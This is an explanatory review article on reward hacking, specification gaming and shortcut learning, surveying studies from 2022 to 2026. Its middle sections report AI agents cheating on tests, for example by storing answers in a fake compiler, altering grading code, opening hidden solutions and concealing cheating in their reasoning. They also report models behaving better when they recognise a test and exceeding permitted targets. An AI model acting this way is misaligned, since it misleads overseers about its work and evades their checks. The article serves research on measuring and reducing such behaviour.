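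Reward hacking can be difficult to produce even deliberately. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit to study how the behaviour emerges. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the group reports "more difficulty than expected" in getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. It suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next, and it switched to another model family that picks up the habit more readily.

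## Do more capable models and larger tasks bring more specification gaming?

Experiments from the months after April 2026 found that language models cheat more often on harder tasks, and that the larger the program an agent has to write, the more its test results can overstate how well the program works. But more capable models have not consistently cheated more than less capable ones, and a model's training seems to matter more than its capability. These findings support a weaker claim than many researchers expect, which is that specification gaming gets worse as AI systems become more capable. In April 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treated that trend as settled and proposed a theory to explain "why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter".

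### Bigger networks, worse traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early evidence for the usual view. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for these settings and scored the agents on a true reward that the training never used. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, but also by training them longer or giving them finer control or better observations.

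In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 10 kilometres to go. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 90 km/h and the average journey takes 6.7 minutes. If it waits on the ramp for an hour, the other 20 travel at 100 km/h. The average speed rises to 95 km/h, but the average journey takes at least 8.6 minutes.

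Making the agents more capable lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, the drop was sudden because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues warned that extrapolating from smaller agents would miss such sudden drops.

With the other four proxies, greater capability did not cause this harm. In one version of Riverraid, the agent earned the proxy reward for surviving longer and shooting less, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they also scored higher.

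These results are now mainly of historical interest. The agents learned a single task from scratch, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, including many descriptions of what people want, before anyone gives it a task.

### Where optimisation stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and got a different answer about model size. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. These predictions are a proxy for real preferences. Measuring how far the proxy goes wrong would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised answers for the smaller models'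 scores, and scored the same answers with the gold model.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers measured how far this moves a model from its usual answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 if the model gives every answer the same probability as before, and it grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n it is

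KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. For reinforcement learning the curve was R(d) = d(α − β ln d). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Answers generated (n) | d | True reward |
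|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 in this example, and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it in an experiment using up to 60,000.

Gold scores were higher when the proxy was a larger reward model or was trained on more data. But a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Both the KL divergence at which the gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for the two models. The larger model gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with.

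Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

The curves have since become more precise. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is a limit on the KL divergence. Raising K helps only until it reaches about ln M, and beyond that the developer risks over-optimising. More data then helps very slowly. To double the gain, ln M has to quadruple, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. In both studies, the true reward depended on how hard the researchers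 optimised and how good the proxy was, so a stronger search can be safe if the proxy improves enough to match it.

### Thirty programs, two sets of tests

For coding agents, which write and revise whole programs, the proxy is usually a set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much passing those tests can overstate a program's quality.

Their 30 tasks, published in May, range from a parser for the data format JSON (about 1,500 lines in a working version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests each check a single feature, and the agent can run them any number of times. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, separate visible tests check whether it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while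 a hidden test may require all three in one query.

The researchers define the "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. A program that passes every visible test and 70% of the hidden ones has a gap of 30 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues ran about 2,000 experiments with agents built on models such as GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap tended to be wider for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the paper's summary, or 27 according to its main text. At that rate, it would be about 50 points wider for the largest task than for the smallest. The worst-case gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over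 25,000.

More capable models, by contrast, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, though even the strongest had some gap. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Weaker models passed about as many visible tests as stronger ones but fewer hidden tests.

### How much of the gap is gaming?

A wide gap can mean that an agent cheated or that it tried to write a good program and failed. Four of the programs in the study show the difference:

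| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C "compiler" made of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| SQL database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler written under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The stored answers are plain cheating, because a compiler is supposed to translate any valid program into machine instructions. The agent instead used an existing compiler to find the correct output for each visible test and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The same run had already produced a genuine compiler, but the search selected the table because it passed more of the visible tests.

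The database had a more ordinary fault. The agent wrote the code for each feature separately, so the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not deliberate. It counts as specification gaming in the broad sense, since the program scored well without doing what its users would want. But it doesn't support the everyday claim that software gets around its instructions, because a rushed human programmer could easily have written the same database.

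The supervised compiler shows how the choice of tests can create a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 developed it against a well-known collection that contained only valid C programs. The compiler handled more than 97% of the valid hidden tests that combined features, but it accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Features that didn't work together were much more common, especially in programs by weaker models, so the wider gaps of these models mostly reflect worse programming rather than more cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives another reason not to treat hidden tests as a cheating detector. On programming problems where cheating was easy, an AI judge identified clear cases very well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

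The effect of code size is also uncertain. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). It is also mixed up with programming language, because seven of the nine shortest tasks are in Python and none of the tasks with 25,000 lines or more are. Most of the long tasks are in C, where small mistakes crash programs more easily. Some results also rest on very few tests. The SQL database has 11 hidden tests, so each is worth 9 points.

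It is still plausible that larger programs do have wider gaps, because they have more pairs of features that can clash, and tests of single features don't reveal those clashes.

Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. An earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, found a stronger effect. Agents had 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a program that ran faster on its own but brought no benefit in a full workload rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This measure also includes failures that involve no gaming, since speeding up one part of a program may not speed up the whole.

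### Harder tasks, more cheating

Recording an agent's actions gives better evidence of cheating than comparing its test scores. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) logged every command and file access while 13 models worked on tasks such as cleaning data, investigating logs and speeding up code. An agent counted as cheating if, for example, it altered the program that measured its results or made up an intermediate file to skip a step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

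Each task also had a harder version, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. An honest solution typically took 23 actions instead of 12. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3% and Claude Opus 4.5's to 1.2%. The increases for models that had rarely cheated are too small to trust individually, but it is very unlikely that all 13 rates would rise by chance.

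Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a similar pattern in text games. They planted loopholes, such as a hidden file containing the solution, and software flagged each use. They made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle harder by adding discs. Most of the five models in this experiment used the loopholes more often as the difficulty rose. In November, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reported that nearly every coding model it covered had tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems.

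One would expect this if agents cheat when it benefits them most. For example, a shortcut that always works raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points if an honest attempt would succeed 90% of the time, and by 70 points if an honest attempt would succeed 30% of the time.

The same reasoning helps explain why capability has no simple effect. A more capable model succeeds honestly more often, so on a fixed set of tasks it has less to gain from cheating. But people give more capable models harder tasks, which can cancel this effect. More capable models may also be better at finding loopholes, and Roth and colleagues found that agents used loopholes less when the loopholes were harder to find.

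The evidence is less clear for longer tasks than for harder ones. Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. But in every type of task, the fifth step was the first to include a hidden check, so agents could no longer confirm that their work was right. Thaman attributes the jump to this change, which would mean that the chain's length did not itself cause it.

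### Capability or training?

Capability alone does not explain the cheating in Thaman's study. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks, 88.5%, and never cheated on the standard versions, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and cheated 11.8% of the time.

Thaman also compared two models with the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly by imitating example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Zero 13.9%, although they completed similar shares of the tasks (77.8% and 81.2%).

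The comparison strongly suggests that training matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the developers also changed other parts of the later training. Thaman found the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where the models that relied most on reinforcement learning for reasoning cheated more than the others. Model families also differ in how readily they learn to cheat, as EleutherAI found with Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

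The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers computer security tests with rules about what a model may do. All five models broke the rules in some runs (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI saw no clear trend in cheating as capability increased, and concluded that the details of each model's training substantially affect how often it cheats. However, five models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

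By contrast, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating generally increased from one release to the next, up to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the share of tasks with a violation rose from 1.28% for GPT-5.5 to 12.82% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 1.49% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 4.48% for Claude Opus 5.

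These percentages match 1 and 10 tasks out of 78 for the OpenAI models, and 1 and 3 out of 67 for the Anthropic models. The OpenAI increase is hard to dismiss as chance, but the Anthropic one could easily be chance. Newer models differ from older ones in training as well as capability, so a rise across releases can't show which caused it.

### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can have very different measured rates of reward hacking in different studies. Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, but Zhao's team classed it as reward hacking on 84% of tasks in their graphics-processor study. Thaman counted actions that broke the intended rules, while Zhao's team counted every improvement that failed to carry over to a realistic workload.

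Even studies that look directly for cheating define it in different ways:

| Study | What counted as cheating | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | An action in the logs that exploited the grading or skipped required work | 0% and 13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues | Using a planted loophole at least once in three games | 8.5% and 28.5% |
| *BAITBENCH* | A judge's verdict that the submitted solution was reward hacking | 20.8% and 76.1% |

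*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in all of its machine-learning tasks, which partly explains why its rates are much higher than Thaman's. Rates also varied with the type of shortcut, averaging 82.5% on one kind of task and 16.3% on another. Roth and colleagues found similar variation within a single model. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of two-player runs but opened the hidden solution in only 10% of single-player runs.

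Some of these actions may not be cheating. The instructions for Roth's games explained the rules but didn't forbid reading other files, so an agent that opened the solution file may just have been exploring. Roth and colleagues accept this, but point out that agents that used a loophole once nearly always used it again. Some agents also acknowledged the rules in their written reasoning before breaking them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, similarly reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code even though they rejected such strategies when asked about them.

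Comparing rates from different studies to find a trend would therefore be a mistake. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoided comparing numbers when the methods measured different things, and they treated METR's cases as examples rather than estimates of how common cheating is. A trend is more informative when it comes from one study in which every model got the same tasks, as in Thaman's comparison of standard and harder versions.

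### What reduces gaming

Removing opportunities to cheat works well. Thaman restricted agents' access to files they didn't need, protected the grading programs and checked each step more strictly. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

Securing the environment doesn't necessarily remove the tendency to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* also used a secured environment, and nearly every model still tried to find the answers. The paper interprets this as a habit learned in training environments where the answers were available. Such a model may try again on a less secure task.

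Telling a model not to cheat helps less reliably. In Roth's games, cheating fell when the instructions asked models to follow the rules and fell further when the instructions explicitly forbade hacking, but it didn't stop. Pressure had little effect, and Claude and Gemini even cheated less when the instructions raised the stakes. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt about producing valid results lowered the average rate by only 6.2 points. GPT-5.4's drop of 24.4 points accounted for most of that, and four of the seven models showed no significant change.

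A precise definition can reduce specification gaming more than a general warning does. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked GPT-6 Astra to show its ability at chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 games. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking, and it didn't use the program in any of five games. If it had still been using the program half the time, the chance of this result would have been about 3%. The original instructions did not specify whether tools counted as part of the model's ability, so some of what looked like cheating may have been a reasonable reading of a vague specification.

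Instructions are even less effective when training rewards the behaviour they forbid. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibitions during reinforcement learning delayed and reduced cheating, but all four models still learned to cheat. When cheating was prohibited, the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning.

More thorough tests have mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that could write the program properly but hadn't been told what to fix. If the task is too difficult for the agent, extra tests may only add demands that it can't meet all at once.

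Zhao's team also asked agents to review their own work for signs of cheating. On the graphics-processor tasks, a review after every apparent improvement lowered the rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems, the same reviews raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%. Asking models afterwards is no more dependable, since AISI found that they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

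### Models released since August 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less on some tests than earlier ones did. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan added in November, cheated in 8.0% of runs. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

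Some of the most capable models available had the lowest rates of cheating, which is evidence against the idea that cheating always rises with capability. Rates also clustered by company, which suggests that developers can reduce the behaviour through training.

But a model that rarely cheats in a test may cheat more elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tempting shortcuts. The model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest. On one task, however, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

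The work took only a couple of days, and its author called it very tentative. If the result holds up, some of the improvement in test scores may come from models recognising tests rather than from a general habit of honesty. Progress has also been uneven. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its permitted targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

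## Do larger trained models rely more on unintended shortcuts?

Larger models have not consistently relied on shortcuts more than smaller ones, and the training data seems to matter more than size. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the situations that matter. Specification gaming exploits a flaw in the score, but a model that relies on shortcuts can behave in ways nobody wanted even when the score is correct, because training rewards any feature that helps predict the right answer.

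### A background that gives the answer away

Suppose a model has to tell water birds from land birds, and 950 of its 1,000 training photographs show the bird in its usual surroundings. A rule based only on the background gets those 950 right. Suppose the best rule based only on the bird gets 900 right, because some birds are small or half hidden. Training then favours the background rule because it is more accurate.

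Suppose people use the model on photographs from zoos and gardens, where the background matches the bird only half the time. The background rule's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing, while the bird rule's stays at 90%. The developers could easily miss the problem if they test the model on spare photographs from the original collection, because the background matches the bird in about 95% of those too.

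The problem comes from which photographs the developers collected. It isn't specification gaming, because every label is correct and the developers do want accurate answers.

Agents, which act rather than label pictures, can have a similar problem called goal misgeneralisation. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a system keeping its skills in a new situation but using them to pursue the wrong goal. In one example, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, a red "expert" visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a red agent that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The trained agent followed this one just as skilfully, even though it could observe that its reward was now negative.

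The reward was correct throughout. But following the red agent earned the same reward during training as visiting the spheres in order, so training did not favour either behaviour.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a related effect in language-model agents. During reinforcement learning, some factual questions carried a tag such as "WEB_INDEX_742", and the agents learned to associate it with using a search tool. When the tag later appeared on maths problems, they made many more searches, which did not help. In the reverse experiment, tags linked to writing code had little effect. The agents had improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, which may be why only the search tags had a strong effect.

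### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A model that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from would have a strong clue to the diagnosis.

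A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones.

The researchers trained another network to detect pneumonia on combined images from Mount Sinai and NIH. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

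| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Ranking the combined images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network did much worse within a single hospital system, where that clue is useless. Its result for Indiana was about the same as for Mount Sinai alone, so its high score on the combined images probably came largely from telling the hospitals apart. The Indiana result is imprecise, though, because only 39 images from there showed pneumonia.

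An experiment supports this explanation. Zech and colleagues selected training images so that pneumonia was equally common at Mount Sinai and NIH, and the resulting model did about as well on Indiana's images as on new ones from those two hospitals. When they instead selected images so that pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's scores rose on new images from the two hospitals but not on Indiana's.

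Collecting images from a smaller area may not solve the problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals, and models trained on images from a single region also did badly elsewhere.

### Rules that are too simple

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the answer, which is known as simplicity bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each training image paired a handwritten digit with a vehicle. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either the digit or the vehicle was enough to give the answer. The trained networks, including larger ones, relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle didn't change their answers. The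 2026 work adds that networks do learn something about the vehicles, which shows up when one keeps only their most important components.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the tendency as a trade-off. Imagine sending somebody the labels for N training pictures in as few bits as possible. You first send a rule for predicting the labels, and then extra bits to correct its errors:

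total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per picture

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per picture. The bird rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. A third rule, which also uses the peculiarities of each place where the photographs were taken, takes 10,000 bits and needs no extra bits per picture.

| Training pictures | Background rule | Bird rule | Rule that uses everything |
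|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,100 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **2,000** | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 | **10,000** |

The rule with the lowest total, in bold, changes as the data grows. With these invented numbers, it is the background rule below 4,500 pictures and the bird rule between 4,500 and 90,000. Above 90,000, it is a rule that relies on details that may be useless in a new place. Marty and colleagues trained networks on coloured handwritten digits and found that the networks moved from one kind of feature to another as the theory predicted.

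More data helps only if the shortcut fails on some of it. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, the shortcut never failed, so no amount of similar data would have made the more complicated rule worth learning.

This reverses the usual explanation of why software misbehaves. The background rule goes wrong because it is too simple, and a more complicated rule would do what the designers wanted. A preference for simple rules can also protect a model, as when it keeps the model from adopting the third rule. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found both effects by adding a misleading pixel to pictures of digits. When the pixel was faint, a training method with a strong simplicity bias did better than one that learned features more evenly, but it did worse when the pixel was bright.

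### Larger models that memorise the exceptions

The best-known evidence that larger models rely more on shortcuts comes from *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used two sets of images. Waterbirds has the same kind of misleading backgrounds as the example above. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. The researchers divided each set into groups, such as water birds on land, and recorded each model's error rate on its worst group.

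| Images | Error of a small model on its worst group | Error of models large enough to fit every training image |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

The larger models made fewer errors on average, so anyone who looked only at the average would have preferred them.

Sagawa and colleagues gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that each group counted equally. In the example with 1,000 photographs, the 50 exceptions would count as much as the other 950. The background rule's weighted score falls to 50%, while the bird rule still scores about 90%, so a small model does best by learning about birds. A large model can memorise individual photographs, so it can score 100% by learning backgrounds and memorising the 50 exceptions, or by learning birds and memorising the 100 difficult photographs. They argue that training tends towards the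 solution with less to memorise, which here is the background rule, but the memorised exceptions don't help the model with new photographs.

In simulations, larger models did worse on rare groups only when the common groups were much bigger and the shortcut was informative enough compared with the real feature. When all the groups were the same size, larger models did better. Without the extra weight, models of every size did badly on their worst group, so larger size made that remedy fail rather than creating the reliance on shortcuts. Another remedy, discarding most of the common images, worked for large models.

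*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range of networks using ordinary training, which gives rare groups no extra weight. Larger networks did no worse on rare groups. Among networks pre-trained on another large dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on a language task. *AGRO* (2022) found that larger pre-trained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy on that language task, but the gap between the two stayed the same.

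These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks were tiny by current standards.

### Shortcuts in newer models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with descriptions, the largest of which had 3.6 billion parameters. One test, UrbanCars, has two shortcuts at once. For example, a model might have to classify a pickup truck as a country car when the picture shows it on a city street next to a traffic light.

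The middle column of the table shows the rank correlation between model size and accuracy. The last column shows the average change in accuracy between models that differed only in size.

| Test | Correlation with size | Change with size alone |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary recognition | 0.68 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, one shortcut, worst group | 0.48 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, two shortcuts, worst group | 0.05 | −4.2 points |

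On UrbanCars, accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, so the fall is not consistent. On CelebA, the positive correlation disappeared in the matched comparisons, probably because larger models often also have better training data. The amount of training data still correlated with accuracy on UrbanCars (0.41). Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size, though the models also differed in design.

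Language models can use the form of a sentence as a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained three sizes of the model OLMo-2 on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works, giving each type of fact its own sentence pattern. They then asked for the same facts using the patterns of other types.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with the usual pattern | Accuracy with another subject's pattern |
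|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The largest model still scored 93% when the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. One model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but such answers were not typical. With random words in the usual pattern, accuracy was only 13% to 24%, and the largest model scored lowest.

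Shaib and colleagues deliberately created the link between pattern and subject, and three model sizes are too few to establish a trend. Other tests show some benefit from size. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (2025) found that larger Qwen2.5 models, up to 72 billion parameters, were generally less sensitive, though not immune, to irrelevant features of the documents they consulted. In *FLUKE* (2025), spelling changes in maths problems affected Llama 3.1 much less at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, but going up to 405 billion brought no further improvement. Adding negations remained a problem at every size.

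Size can also make a model better at finding shortcuts. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) put misleading cues in the worked examples of a prompt and found that larger models were more likely to follow them. Models could pick up a cue that appeared only once. Learning quickly from examples is useful, but models can learn misleading patterns the same way.

Developers can train a model not to rely on a shortcut they know about. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) did this for Waterbirds by penalising the model for relying on a chosen concept, even when the background predicted every training label. During training, the concept sometimes moved to a different part of the model's internal representation or changed form, so the penalty no longer covered it. This resembles how Krcah's creatures kept finding loopholes in his score for jumping.

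### The hot mess hypothesis

Shortcuts produce consistent errors. A model that identifies animals by the background will misjudge a duck on a lawn every time. The hot mess hypothesis is that more capable systems mostly fail by acting inconsistently rather than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested it with a small survey. Four volunteers listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked them by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single consistent goal explains their behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent.

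Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters were acquaintances with similar backgrounds, and they disagreed widely about coherence. He also pointed out that clever behaviour may look incoherent because people don't understand the plan behind it.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

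error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer four times:

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
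| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9, 12, 9, 12 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |

The model that answers 9 and 12 is much more accurate than the one that always answers 13, but its error-incoherence is far higher. Error-incoherence describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a similar formula based on probabilities.

Their clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

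Larger models in the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

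Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected, but an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file, with other attempts.

Critics objected to both the conclusions and the wording. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argued that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. He also noted that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In replies to his post, members of the team accepted that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. They called the relation with size complex but maintained that the relation with length was extremely robust.

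*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions what the result about length means. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could lead to any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

The results are also weak evidence about specification gaming, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believed that their training goals were sound. They divide bias into failing to learn the training goal and having a training goal that differs from what people intended. Greater capability can reduce the first kind, along with variance, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen goal. They worry that when the goal is badly chosen, the second kind would come to dominate the errors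 of more capable models.

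## Can a complex program be held to its specification?

A complex program can be held to its specification if somebody can state the specification precisely and prove that the program meets it. Formal verification does this with a machine-checked proof that holds for every input it covers. Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could settle such questions for every program, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. People have proved an operating system kernel and a compiler correct, so complex software doesn't always deviate from its specification.

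### A proof about a loop

This function divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction:

```
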